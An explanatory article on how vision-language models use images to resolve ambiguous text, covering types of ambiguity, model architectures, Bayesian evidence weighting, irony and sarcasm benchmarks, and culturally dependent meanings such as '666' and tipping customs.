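# How vision-language models use images to decide what an ambiguous phrase means

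## What cross-modal ambiguity is and how a model receives an image

Cross-modal ambiguity arises when a text or an image has several possible interpretations on its own, and a reader needs both to choose one. For example, the speaker of "I'm going to the bank" probably wants to deposit money if the sentence appears beside a photograph of a bank branch, but is heading for the water if the photograph shows a riverside. A vision-language model takes images and text together and either answers in text or scores how well an image and a text match. Given the bank sentence with each photograph in turn, the model has to arrive at two different meanings from the same wording.

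*MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence as a test item. Its benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, has 1,278 items in Chinese, English and Malay. In the bank item, a second person replies by wishing the speaker luck with the fishing, and the model has to decide whether the two people have misunderstood each other. The answer is no if the image shows a riverside and yes if it shows a bank branch. The model has to work out what "bank" means to answer, which is closer to how people deal with ambiguity in ordinary use than a direct question about the word's meaning would be.

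A reading is one of the meanings a phrase can have, and the usual reading is the one a person or model would choose from the text alone. The usual reading can be so strong that nobody notices the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) gives the example "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds", which could grammatically mean that the same person is in an accident every 10 seconds. A model that always chose the usual reading would therefore seem competent in most conversations and fail only when an image called for a different one.

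*TRIAD* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a pass-or-fail test for each item. The benchmark adds sound as a third input, but the same rule works with two. Exactly one answer must fit the text and image together, and more than one must fit either one alone. The rule applies to the answers, not to how clear the picture looks. A sharp photograph of a bank branch passes, because by itself it gives no clue to a conversation about fishing. Such items are hard to write. Five annotators checked each candidate, and only about 40 percent survived this and the other checks.

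### The kinds of ambiguity

In the bank example, one word has two senses. Linguists call this homonymy when the senses are unrelated and polysemy when one sense extends another. Wang and colleagues' example of polysemy is "I'm standing on the shoulders of giants now", which is a metaphor about earlier thinkers unless the picture comes from *Gulliver's Travels*, where it is literal. Many cognitive linguists doubt that there is a principled way to separate homonymy from polysemy. In both cases, the model has to work out which sense is meant.

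In other cases each word has a clear meaning, but the sentence can be parsed in more than one way. *LaViSA* (Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino, 2026) gives the example "a horse and a bird flying", where a picture shows whether both animals are in the air or only the bird. Its benchmark covers seven such patterns, including whether an adjective describes one noun or both ("a green bag and chair") and what an omitted phrase stands for. Similarly, "The chicken is ready to eat" can mean that the chicken will eat or be eaten, and a picture of a hungry hen or of a roast shows which is meant. In Chinese, 我的门没有锁 can mean that a door has no lock or that nobody has locked it, because 锁 is both a noun and a verb, and a translator into English has to choose one meaning.

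Reference is a third source of ambiguity. "Take that mug" is ambiguous when there are two mugs on the table. In such cases the image may create the ambiguity, and the listener has to use the earlier conversation to resolve it. In *Seeing Isn't Resolving*, Cecchinato, Inadumi and colleagues (2026) built 480 scenes from a robot's point of view with instructions in Japanese, a language whose speakers often leave out the object and say only "take". They asked models whether each instruction was ambiguous, given the scene. Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, flagged 96.7 percent of the instructions with an unclear pronoun and every one with an omitted object, but only 32.8 percent of those that named an object plainly while the scene held several of them. It also left 94.4 percent of the clear instructions unflagged, so it was not simply calling everything ambiguous. It seems to have relied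 on the wording and largely missed that several objects in the scene matched the name.

Some phrases are ambiguous only to a reader with specialist knowledge. "The bridge needs replacing" refers to false teeth beside a picture of a dental surgery, and to a small piece of carved wood beside a picture of a violin. A reader who knows neither term will get little from either picture. Wang and colleagues define this specialist class loosely, as whatever depends on the viewer's knowledge, expertise or situation. Their example is "His brother is taller than him", where one picture shows the brother standing on higher ground, which takes hardly any expertise to understand.

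Interpreting an ambiguous phrase can also depend on knowing a cultural convention. For example, a cook might report that an Italian friend finds the pasta "unbelievable". If the picture shows the cook respecting Italian tradition, the remark is praise. If it shows someone breaking the pasta, the remark is closer to a complaint, because many Italians regard that as disrespectful. A model that doesn't know this custom can't use the picture to interpret the remark, however well it recognises broken spaghetti.

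The last kind is dual ambiguity, where text and image are both ambiguous and each helps to settle the other. The example in *MUCAR* is "My wife and I met a couple on the boat", with a picture that doesn't make clear which woman is the wife. The sentence could mean that the meeting took place on the boat or that the couple was on it. The picture's setting, such as a riverbank or a cruise deck, helps show which reading is meant, and a hint in the text about the speaker's age helps identify the wife. Two texts and two pictures make four combinations, each with its own answer. Of the 1,278 items, 372 are of this kind.

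These labels overlap because "specialist" and "cultural" describe the knowledge a reader needs, while the others describe where in the language the ambiguity arises. One phrase can therefore fall under two labels, and different benchmarks classify the same sentence differently. The kind of ambiguity still affects how hard a text is for models. *MMA* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) paired each ambiguous text with two images, tested 25 models, and found that they did best when the ambiguity lay in a word's sense and worst when it lay in the sentence structure.

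### Vagueness and missing information

An image can also help with phrases that are unclear without being ambiguous. "Bald" is vague: it has one meaning with no sharp boundary, and a photograph of a man with thinning hair doesn't settle whether he is bald. "My aunt" also has one meaning, but it doesn't specify whether she is a mother's sister or a father's. A family photograph might supply that detail without changing the meaning of "aunt". The word "I" refers to different people depending on who is speaking, but it follows a single fixed rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes all of these from ambiguity, in which a word or sentence has two or more distinct meanings, though it acknowledges that some cases are hard to classify. For example, someone who orders filet mignon expects it cooked in a restaurant and raw at a butcher's, but it would be odd to conclude that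 the phrase has two meanings.

By this stricter standard, "take that mug" is arguably missing information rather than ambiguous, because "mug" means the same thing whichever mug the speaker wants. Benchmark builders still call it ambiguous. This broader usage does little harm if readers remember that a model can interpret every word correctly and still fail such an item because it doesn't find the right object.

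### An early system

*Do You See What I Mean?* (Berzak, Barbu and colleagues, 2015) was the first systematic attempt to have a machine resolve sentence-level ambiguity using video. The researchers wrote 237 ambiguous sentences, 213 with two readings and 24 with three, and filmed actors performing every reading, producing 1,679 short videos. In "Sam approached the chair with a bag", for example, either Sam or the chair has the bag. The researchers supplied the readings of each sentence in advance as logical formulas. "Claire and Bill moved a chair" has one formula with a single chair and another with two different chairs.

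The system then scored the formulas one at a time. Object detectors marked possible people, bags, chairs and telescopes in every frame. For each person or thing in the formula, a tracker chose a path through those marks, and for each relation, such as "move" or "hold", a small statistical model scored how well the paths fitted it. The system found the best total score for each reading and returned the reading with the highest. It was right 75.36 percent of the time, compared with 49.04 percent for guessing. It did best on ambiguities in sentence structure, at 84.26 percent, and worst on those involving pronouns and omitted phrases, at 64.44 percent. Most errors came from the detectors, which performed poorly when a hand half hid a telescope.

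The setting was narrow, with a handful of verbs, indoor scenes, and detectors trained on other parts of the same footage. Lee and colleagues, whose own benchmark has 700 sentences and 1,503 generated images, consider the corpus too small and too poorly annotated for testing current models. The work did establish that visual evidence can select a reading once a person has listed the candidates. Image-text matching models still need that list, but generative models do not.

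### Image-text matching models

A matching model has two encoders, networks that turn an input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. One encodes the image, the other encodes the text, and the model compares the two vectors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced the best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs collected from the internet. For each training batch of N images and their N texts, CLIP computes the cosine similarity of all N × N pairings. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the N real pairs and lowers the rest.

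To choose between two readings with such a model, one writes each as a clear sentence ("a person going to a bank branch", "a person going to a riverbank"), encodes both, and picks the one whose encoding is closer to the image's. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned factor and converts them into probabilities that sum to one. With a factor of 100, the maximum that Radford and colleagues allowed, similarities of 0.28 and 0.25 become roughly 95 and 5 percent, so a small difference in similarity can produce a large difference in probability.

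An ambiguous sentence is a poor input on its own because the text encoder never receives the image, so "bank" gets the same vector whichever photograph accompanies it. Radford and colleagues had this problem when they classified images by class name. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and in a collection of pet photographs the word "boxer" could as easily mean an athlete as a dog. Adding "a type of pet" to the pet labels worked well, but in effect a person had resolved the ambiguity beforehand.

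*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduces SigLIP, which keeps CLIP's two encoders but trains them to decide separately whether each image-text pair matches. The match probability is 1 / (1 + e^−(t·s + b)), where s is the cosine similarity and t and b are learned numbers. CLIP's probabilities are relative to the other candidates, so one candidate always comes out ahead. SigLIP scores each pair independently, so in principle two readings can both match a picture, or neither can. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) presents a multilingual successor also meant to supply image features to generative models.

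### Generative models

A generative model answers in words. It joins an image encoder to a language model, and the encoder is often reused from a matching model. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, describes a SigLIP encoder inside Google's open model Gemma 3. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how Gemma 3 processes an image. The model resizes the image to 896 × 896 pixels and divides it into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, each 14 × 14 pixels. The encoder produces one vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring vectors reduces the grid to 16 × 16, or 256 vectors. A final projection gives each vector the length the language model expects, which is 2,560 numbers in the 4-billion-parameter version.

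Those 256 vectors are image tokens. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented as vectors, and the image tokens join the same sequence. In Qwen2.5-VL, the patch vectors go into the context "like the embedding of any other token" (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). The model then writes its answer one token at a time. According to *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026), the probability of the next token depends on the image tokens, the prompt and whatever the model has written so far. No step lists the possible meanings of "bank", so if the model settles on one, it does so within this calculation.

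Attention lets the model use the image when it processes words. At each layer, the model updates the vector at each position by adding a weighted average of the vectors at the positions it can attend to, using weights it computes. The 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 has 34 layers, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). The vector at "bank" can therefore include information about the river in the image, but the model may still favor the word's usual meaning.

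Text tokens attend only to what comes before them, so the vector at "bank" can include information from the image only if the image precedes the sentence. If the image follows, only later tokens can combine the word with the image. Image patches have no natural left-to-right order, so Gemma 3 and ZAYA1-VL let image tokens attend to one another in both directions.

Compression can lose small details that may decide what a phrase means, such as the lettering over a door. Each of Gemma 3's 256 tokens covers 56 × 56 pixels, whereas ZAYA1-VL merges patches only two by two, so each of its tokens covers 28 × 28. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* acknowledges that fixed resizing can make text unreadable and small objects disappear. To compensate, the model can crop an image into several full-size pieces.

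Some recent models drop the image encoder. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that projects raw patches of 48 × 48 pixels into the language model with a single matrix of 35 million parameters, while the larger Gemma 4 models use an encoder of 550 million. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models with and without a pretrained encoder to measure what might be lost by dropping it. They compared how well each model predicted text when given the real image, the same image with its patches shuffled, or a plain grey image. With shuffled patches, the two designs did about equally well on five of six image types. The encoder helped models use the arrangement of an image's parts, especially to read text. On digits in answers about documents, the image raised accuracy from 62 to 90 percent with the encoder, but by only 2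 to 3 points without it.

Sam holding the bag and the bag on the chair differ in how the people and objects are arranged, so a model that is weak at using arrangement would miss many of the cues in this field. But the weakness is not necessarily permanent. On the same document images, Ge and colleagues found that larger public models without encoders, including Gemma 4 12B, got nearly as much from the arrangement as recent models with encoders did, and the ranges for the two groups overlapped.

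## How an image picks out one meaning

Berzak and colleagues' system in effect treated all readings as equally likely before it processed the video, but they seldom are. Most people who say "I'm going to the bank" want money, so a listener needs fairly strong evidence to conclude that a particular speaker is heading for the river.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, takes both things into account:

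P(reading | text, image) ∝ P(reading | text) × P(image | reading, text)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(reading | text) is the prior, the probability of a reading before the reader looks at the image. P(image | reading, text) is the likelihood, the probability of this image if the speaker meant that reading. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each reading, then dividing each product by the sum of all the products, gives probabilities that sum to one.

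Vision researchers apply the same rule to seeing. According to *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science* (2026), the likelihood alone does not settle what a picture shows, because more than one object can produce the same image, and a viewer needs prior knowledge of the world to arrive at one interpretation. Similarly, a photograph of a river does not by itself settle what "bank" means, because the speaker may be about to visit a bank branch in a riverside town.

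### The bank example in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that the text alone gives the financial reading a probability of 0.8 and the river reading 0.2, and that the accompanying photograph is 20 times as likely under the river reading as under the financial one. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for finance and 0.2 × 20 = 4 for the river, so the probability of the river reading rises to 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83. If the photograph is only 3 times as likely under the river reading, the products are 0.8 and 0.6, and the probability of the river reading is about 0.43. The image has more than doubled that probability, but the financial reading is still more likely.

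The financial reading starts out 4 times as probable as the river reading, so the image must be more than 4 times as likely under the river reading to reverse the choice. If the prior for finance were 0.95, the image would have to be more than 19 times as likely, and the photograph that gave the river reading a probability of 0.83 would give it 0.51. A model that keeps the usual reading may therefore be weighing weak evidence correctly rather than ignoring the image.

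The strength of the evidence depends on how much more likely the photograph is under one reading than the other, not on how sharp or striking it is. A picture of a river is weak evidence if the speaker lives beside one and photographs it on every errand. A fishing rod in the corner of the frame could be much stronger. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) found in *Believing Is Seeing* that when a picture contradicts what a model expects, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot, the evidence is in particular objects. When they cropped such pictures to the unexpected object, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon kept the answer that the image supported in 83 to 91 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 51 percent for a random crop of the same size.

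An image-text matching model can carry out a version of this calculation if someone supplies the readings. Kwon, Garodia and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Meets Definitions*, did this for the reverse task, in which a model sees a short phrase such as "Angora city" and must choose the right one of ten images. CLIP on its own picked an Angora cat. The researchers took the dictionary senses of "Angora" and computed, for each image:

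P(image | phrase) = Σ P(image | sense, phrase) × P(sense | phrase)

The method sums over the senses and raised CLIP's accuracy from 73.0 to 82.0 percent across 12,896 examples, without further training. Not all of the gain came from resolving ambiguity, because accuracy also rose from 71 to 86 percent on words with only one dictionary sense. For those words, the definition gave CLIP more information about what the image should show.

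### Adding up the evidence

The rule becomes simpler if, once the reading is fixed, the image no longer depends on the wording. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, make this assumption, known as conditional independence, and write the rule in log-odds. The log-odds of a reading are the logarithm of its probability divided by that of its rival, and they turn multiplication into addition:

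log-odds with text and image = prior log-odds + evidence from text + evidence from image

Here "prior" means the preference between meanings before the text or image is considered. In the bank example, the prior and the text together give the river meaning log-odds of ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39. The stronger photograph adds ln 20 = 3.00, which brings the total to 1.61, a probability of 0.83. The weaker one adds 1.10, so the total stays below zero and the financial meaning remains more likely.

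The image and the caption are not always independent evidence of what a phrase means. Someone who writes a caption while looking at a photograph may just repeat what it shows, and a reader who adds the evidence from both then counts the same information twice.

Barua and colleagues tested whether models add evidence in this way. They used 2,765 questions, each with an image and a passage that supported different answers, such as a photograph of a blue sky and a passage about a gray one. They blurred the images and replaced words in the passages to varying degrees, then measured each model's preference with both inputs, with either one, and with neither. A sum of the two single-input preferences, with one fitted weight for text and one for images, accounted for 80 to 86 percent of the variation in the preference with both inputs in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and for 69 percent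 in Gemma3-4B. A rule of following whichever input gave the more confident answer did worse by 22 to 35 points, which counts against the idea that models simply pick one source. An unweighted sum also did worse, by 14 to 32 points.

A model that read both inputs correctly would give each a weight of 1. In *The Illusion of Grounding*, Basavaraj and Chandel (2026) estimated the weights for four open models on 2,000 questions in which a document contradicted the photograph. All the weights fell below 1, ranging from 0.59 to 0.90 for images and from 0.61 to 0.78 for text. Two LLaVA models gave text 23 and 32 percent more weight than images, while InternVL3-8B gave text about a third less.

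A low weight on the image can change the outcome. If a model gave the text its full weight and the bank photograph only 0.6, evidence of 20 to 1 would count as about 6 to 1. The river reading would fall from 0.83 to 0.60, and the photograph would have to be about 10 times likelier under that reading, rather than 4, to overturn the usual reading. This example extrapolates from the two studies, which both set false text against an image. The sentence about the bank is true and the image only has to show what it means, so models may weigh the image differently.

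### Three routes to opposite meanings

The two readings of "bank" are merely different. In other phrases the image decides between opposites, and this can happen in three ways.

Some expressions have two conventional senses, one positive and one negative. "That kid is sick" is praise beside a picture of a skateboarder in mid-air, but beside a picture of a hospital bed it means the kid is ill. "666" also has two such senses, since it is applause in Chinese internet slang and the number of the beast in Christian tradition. Because both senses are already established, a model that knows them only has to choose between them.

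In other cases the roles are swapped, as in "The chicken is ready to eat", where the chicken either eats or is eaten. Wang and colleagues ask what the subject of the sentence is going to eat, and the right answer is "chicken feed" beside one picture and "chicken" beside the other. A roast chicken can't eat anything, so the likelihood of that picture is practically zero if the chicken is the one eating, and it would outweigh even a very strong prior for that reading. A picture of a live hen is weaker evidence, because a farmer might say the same words about a bird that is ready for slaughter.

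The third route is irony, where the words keep their literal sense but the speaker means the opposite. The image contradicts the words, as when someone posts "The weather is amazing" above a photograph of a blizzard. No dictionary entry for "amazing" includes the ironic meaning, so a reader who considers only the literal readings will miss it.

### How irony enters the calculation

Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)²*, show why that omission rules out non-literal meanings. They prove that the standard Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model of how listeners infer what a speaker intends, gives zero probability to every meaning that the literal words exclude. Suppose the speaker could mean that the weather is terrible, bad, ok, good or amazing. "The weather is amazing" literally fits only "amazing", so the other four meanings get a probability of zero, and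 zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. Even in the blizzard, the modeled listener concludes that the speaker thinks the weather is amazing.

Their remedy is to treat the speaker's strategy, such as literal speech or irony, as a further unknown:

P(meaning | text, image) = Σ P(meaning | text, image, strategy) × P(strategy | text, image)

If the blizzard in the image makes it, say, 90 percent likely that "amazing" is ironic, and the ironic meaning is "terrible", then "terrible" gets a probability of about 90 percent. The image both makes irony plausible and shows what the weather is really like.

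Irony is plausible when the literal meaning is very unlikely. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes an earlier model by Kao and Goodman, in which somebody says "It's terrible out" on a sunny day in California. Terrible weather is rare there, so the listener doubts the literal meaning and infers that the speaker feels strongly about how good the weather is.

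Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues compared their model with the judgments of 120 people, who interpreted five statements about the weather alongside nine pictures. The model's probabilities differed from the participants' by 0.123 on average, slightly less than the 0.128 for a model in the style of Kao and Goodman's. However, the researchers took the probability of irony from people's answers, and their model received each picture as a label rather than as pixels. The experiment therefore supports the model's step from irony to the intended meaning, but doesn't test whether a machine can recognise irony from a photograph.

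Recognizing sarcasm is harder than spotting a contradiction, since a caption can also contradict a photograph because somebody attached the wrong one. *PragMatch* (Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh, 2026) tests whether models can tell the difference. It takes 1,000 images from sarcastic social media posts and gives each one three captions: the original sarcastic caption, a machine-written description of the image, and a machine-written description of a different but similar-looking image. The model has to decide whether each caption is sarcastic with respect to the image. Item accuracy is the share of sarcastic and mismatched captions that the model judges correctly. Pair accuracy is the share of images for which it judges both of these captions correctly. Random guessing gives 50 percent item accuracy and 25 percent pair accuracy.

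| | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Two human annotators (400 captions) | 85.8 | 71.5 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 74.2 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.6 | 13.4 |
| Idefics2-8B | 53.5 | 10.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 52.9 | 7.4 |

The three weakest models answered "no" to almost everything and recognised only 8 to 14 percent of the sarcastic captions. Qwen3-VL-32B matched the annotators, although they judged only a subset. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, however, it labelled most of the mismatched captions sarcastic, and its pair accuracy fell to 11.9 percent. When they added words that signal sarcasm to the mismatched captions, without making the captions more sarcastic, its accuracy on those captions fell from 86.3 to 23.9 percent.

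### What makes a test item fair

Even the good score is hard to interpret, because the answers could usually be predicted from the captions alone. Mukhametsharip and colleagues trained a simple classifier without the images, and it reached 99.6 percent item accuracy. People had written the sarcastic captions and models had written the others, so the classifier could tell them apart by style. Qwen3-VL-32B still had a pair accuracy of 53.8 percent without the images.

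The pass-or-fail rule that Kang and colleagues apply to each item excludes such cases. Let Y(S) be the set of answer options that are consistent with the inputs in S. For text and image, an item is fair if:

- |Y(text, image)| = 1
- |Y(text)| > 1 and |Y(image)| > 1

The bars count the options in each set, so the full input must leave one answer and each reduced input several.

Each test item needs a single correct answer, or a model could be marked wrong for a reasonable reading. If the photograph in the bank example showed a branch office on a riverside, both meanings would fit. Sarcasm comes close to this problem. The two PragMatch annotators agreed on 77.5 percent of the captions, a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.84 for the answers in Kang and colleagues' benchmark.

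The text alone and the image alone must each leave several possible answers, or a model could succeed without using both. "I'm going to the bank to deposit my wages" has only one sensible reading, so a model could interpret it correctly without looking at the photograph. If the image answers the question by itself, the model could ignore the text. In both cases, a high score would not show whether the model can combine text and image.

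To check the condition, Kang and colleagues required annotators to write down at least two options that each reduced input left open. This catches clues that a person would notice, but probably not a difference in style between two sets of captions, which a classifier can learn from thousands of examples. Models did answer many of the items correctly with an input missing.

The condition also counts options regardless of their probabilities. The bank sentence meets it because the river reading is possible, even if the finance reading is four times as probable. A model that always chose finance would be right whenever the photograph showed a bank branch. For this reason, Wang and colleagues present the same text with different images that require different answers. With one image for each of two readings, a model that always gives the usual reading gets half of the items right but never both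 items in a pair.

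## Slang, numbers and customs whose meaning depends on culture

"666" is harder than "bank" because most English-speaking adults know both senses of "bank", while a person can use "666" for years in one sense without learning the other. Wang and colleagues show models the number beside one of two photographs. With the Forbidden City in Beijing, the right answer is "positive", since Chinese internet users write "666" to mean "awesome" or "skillful". With Notre-Dame in Paris, it is "negative", since 666 is the biblical number of the beast.

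The biblical sense comes from the Book of Revelation (13:18), where 666 is the number of a beast that makes war on the faithful. The Chinese sense is usually explained by the word for six, 六 (liù), sounding similar to 溜 (liū), which can describe something done smoothly. Repeating the digit strengthens the praise. The two senses are unrelated, so a reader who knows one can't work out the other. Often neither applies, as when 666 appears on a door or a price tag.

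### From a landmark to a meaning

A landmark is a cultural cue, something in an image that suggests whose conventions apply. To use this cue, a model has to recognise the building, infer the place, infer whose conventions the writer follows, and choose the number's meaning in that community. Recognising the Forbidden City makes it nearly certain that the place is Beijing, but the writer's community is much less certain, because the person who typed "666" under the photograph may be a tourist or a commenter who has never been there.

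Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that a writer who follows Chinese internet usage means praise by "666" with probability 0.95, and a writer who follows Western Christian usage means praise with probability 0.1. If the photograph makes it 70 percent likely that the writer belongs to the Chinese group, then

P(praise | photo) = 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.695

or about 0.70. A model that had recognised the building and knew both senses perfectly would still be wrong about three times in ten if it always answered "positive" here. More generally, if c is the probability that the writer follows Chinese usage, the probability of praise is 0.1 + 0.85c, and it passes one half when c reaches about 0.47.

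The probability that the poster belongs to the Chinese group, c, depends heavily on information outside the picture, such as who uses the website. Suppose a member of the Western group is 20 times as likely as a member of the Chinese group to post a photograph of Notre-Dame. On a website with equal numbers of both, c is 1/21, or about 0.05, and the probability of praise is 0.14, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' answer. On a Chinese website where 99 of every 100 users belong to the Chinese group, the photograph only reduces the odds that the poster belongs to that group from 99 to 1 to about 5 to 1. Then c is about 0.83 and the probability of praise is 0.81, so the same number under the same photograph is most likely praise.

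The writer's choice of words is evidence too. People who use "666" as everyday applause are probably much more likely to type it under a holiday photograph than people who associate it with the devil. If they are ten times as likely, the odds that a writer on the evenly split website is one of them rise from 1:20 to 1:2, and the probability of praise rises from 0.14 to 0.38. With the Notre-Dame photograph, the negative sense is still more likely, but only modestly.

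### Tips and pasta

A question can also tell the model something it would otherwise have to guess. In another of Wang and colleagues' items, the sentence is "Please tip me". The question states that the picture shows the customer's cultural background, and asks what the customer's attitude will be. The answer is "positive" for New York, where customers are accustomed to tipping, and "confused" for Chongqing, where they are not. The model does not have to guess whether the customer is a local, but it still has to recognise the city and know the custom.

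The label "positive" also overstates the New Yorker's reaction, because someone accustomed to tipping may not be pleased when a waiter asks for a tip. The explanations generalize from the two cities to "Western societies" and "Eastern societies", but a skyline is weak evidence for such broad claims.

The models failed on this item in different ways. InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ, a small open model, chose "positive" for both cities when it had to reply with only a letter. When it reasoned first, it identified the Chinese architecture, stated that tipping is not traditional in China, and answered both versions correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also chose "positive" for both cities without reasoning. Reasoning made its New York answer worse, as it wrote that the skyline gave no direct indication of the customer's background and chose "confused". For Chongqing, it described the lively riverbank and concluded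 that the customer might feel positive about the culture on display. MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused to answer either version.

Qwen's objection would be fair for "666", but it was a mistake here because the picture's meaning was already given in the question.

The item about the Italian friend and the broken pasta requires even less inference, because the text gives the friend's nationality instead of leaving it to be deduced from the scenery. The model only has to generalise about Italian attitudes, and the "maybe" in both answers ("maybe a little happy", "maybe a little unhappy") allows for an Italian friend who doesn't mind.

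### Scores on the cultural items

Wang and colleagues put 90 of their 1,278 items in the cultural category, 66 in English and 24 in Chinese. None of the 332 Malay items is in this category. The results below come from the easier version of the test, which has no added distractor options.

| | Item accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO-AWQ | 60.00 | 21.95 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60.00 | 21.95 |
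| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 58.82 | 19.51 |
| GPT-4o | 47.06 | 28.57 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.91 | 25.00 |
| GPT-4V | 38.82 | 19.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.88 | 0.00 |
| Guessing between two options | 50 | 25 |

The last row assumes two options per question, as in the published examples. If so, none of these models did clearly better than guessing on both measures. The sample is also small. GPT-4o's 47.06 percent corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 85, although the category has 90 items, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 58 percent. Wang and colleagues' discussion gives GPT-4o's score as 34.12 percent, which conflicts with their results table.

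InternVL2.5 had the joint highest item accuracy in the table, but it usually gave the same answer whichever picture it saw. Its percentages correspond to 51 correct answers and 9 fully correct pairs out of 41. Those 9 pairs account for 18 correct answers, which leaves 33 for the other 32 pairs, or almost exactly one each. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets one right per pair.

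Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is too far below chance to measure cultural knowledge. It is more likely low because the model often returned no valid option, as MiniCPM-o did with the tipping question.

The language of the instructions, a possible cultural cue, gave no consistent advantage. InternVL2.5's item accuracy was 60.00 percent with English instructions, 60.00 with Chinese and 62.35 with Malay. LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 60.00 percent with English to 51.76 with Chinese and 50.58 with Malay.

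### What newer models know

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and models' cultural knowledge has improved a good deal since. *PUMA* (Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 image questions about Poland, 100 each on history and culture, contemporary life, and geography and environment. A program grades the answers by checking for required words and phrases. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 82, 83 and 85 percent of the three sets correctly, compared with 70, 72 and 72 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 50, 40 and 53 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Phi-4-Multimodal, a small open model, answered 2, 2 and 5 percent correctly.

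When a model as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro misinterprets "666", the reason is probably seldom that it doesn't know the Forbidden City or the slang. The uncertain step is deciding whether Chinese conventions apply, and the Polish set doesn't test that step because all its questions are about Poland.

Interpreting emoji requires a different kind of cultural knowledge. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang et al., March 2026) presents a benchmark of more than 13,000 items on symbols ranging from handwritten characters to circuit diagrams. The cultural part consists of emoji sequences that stand for words, English expressions or Chinese idioms. The models tested included GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

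The models often understood individual emoji and could combine them into common English expressions. They did worse when a sequence included a negation or depended on a convention that the icons don't show, and many fell back on a more familiar phrase. Chinese idioms were even harder because an emoji may stand for a word that sounds like the name of the thing it depicts. The models recovered many of the right characters but far fewer complete idioms. "666" relies on the same kind of sound association, but a model can learn "666" as a fixed expression, while it has to work out each emoji puzzle from scratch.

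Li and colleagues also found that models across the benchmark often did poorly at recognising symbols but appeared to do better on harder reasoning tasks. By contrast, five bilingual people who answered a sample of 1,000 items did best on recognition. The researchers conclude that models often use language patterns and memorised templates to make up for what they fail to recognise in an image. For example, a model shown "666" beside the Forbidden City could answer "positive" without recognising the palace, because "666" is usually read as praise.

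Each sequence in the emoji study has a single intended expression, so the study doesn't test whether a model can switch conventions. A thumbs-up could test this, because its correct interpretation differs between countries.

### How strongly scenery sways a model

Scenery, such as the landmark in the "666" item, can influence models too much. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with food in *World in a Frame*. They collected pictures of 247 dishes from 30 countries, removed the backgrounds, and used image-editing models to place the dishes in front of landmarks and streets from five continents. They asked ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to name each dish and the country most closely associated with it.

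Adding a background lowered the models' accuracy at identifying a dish's country of origin by about 14 points, even though where a dish is eaten does not change its origin. The models kept their original answer only 20 to 40 percent of the time, and about 40 percent of their answers moved towards the culture in the background. Adding a second dish from another country was less distracting, and models kept 40 to 80 percent of their answers. Averaged over both kinds of distraction, 15 percent of answers changed to the country of the distracting background or dish, and another 12 percent changed to a country on the same continent.

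Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5 overall, but its answers shifted to the distracting country more often. Answers from the two Qwen3-VL models shifted most often, at 26.6 percent for the smaller model and 23.3 percent for the larger. Kim and colleagues also tried step-by-step reasoning on two open models. It sometimes raised accuracy, but the new errors often came from relying even more on the background.

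Any added object might confuse a model, so the researchers repeated the test on Gemini with an apple, a car, scissors and a teddy bear. Compared with these objects, the cultural distractions generally left accuracy similar or lower and made the answers less consistent. The images in the main experiment were artificial, but a test on 100 real photographs of two dishes together agreed with its results. Models did better when both dishes came from the same culture and worse when they came from different ones. These photographs didn't test landmarks.

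Whether a model should rely on the background therefore depends on the question. A model that always inferred the culture from the buildings in an image would do well on "666" but badly on a bowl of ramen in front of the Eiffel Tower. To do well on both, it would need to use the setting to interpret slang, whose meaning depends on who is using it, but not to identify where a dish comes from.

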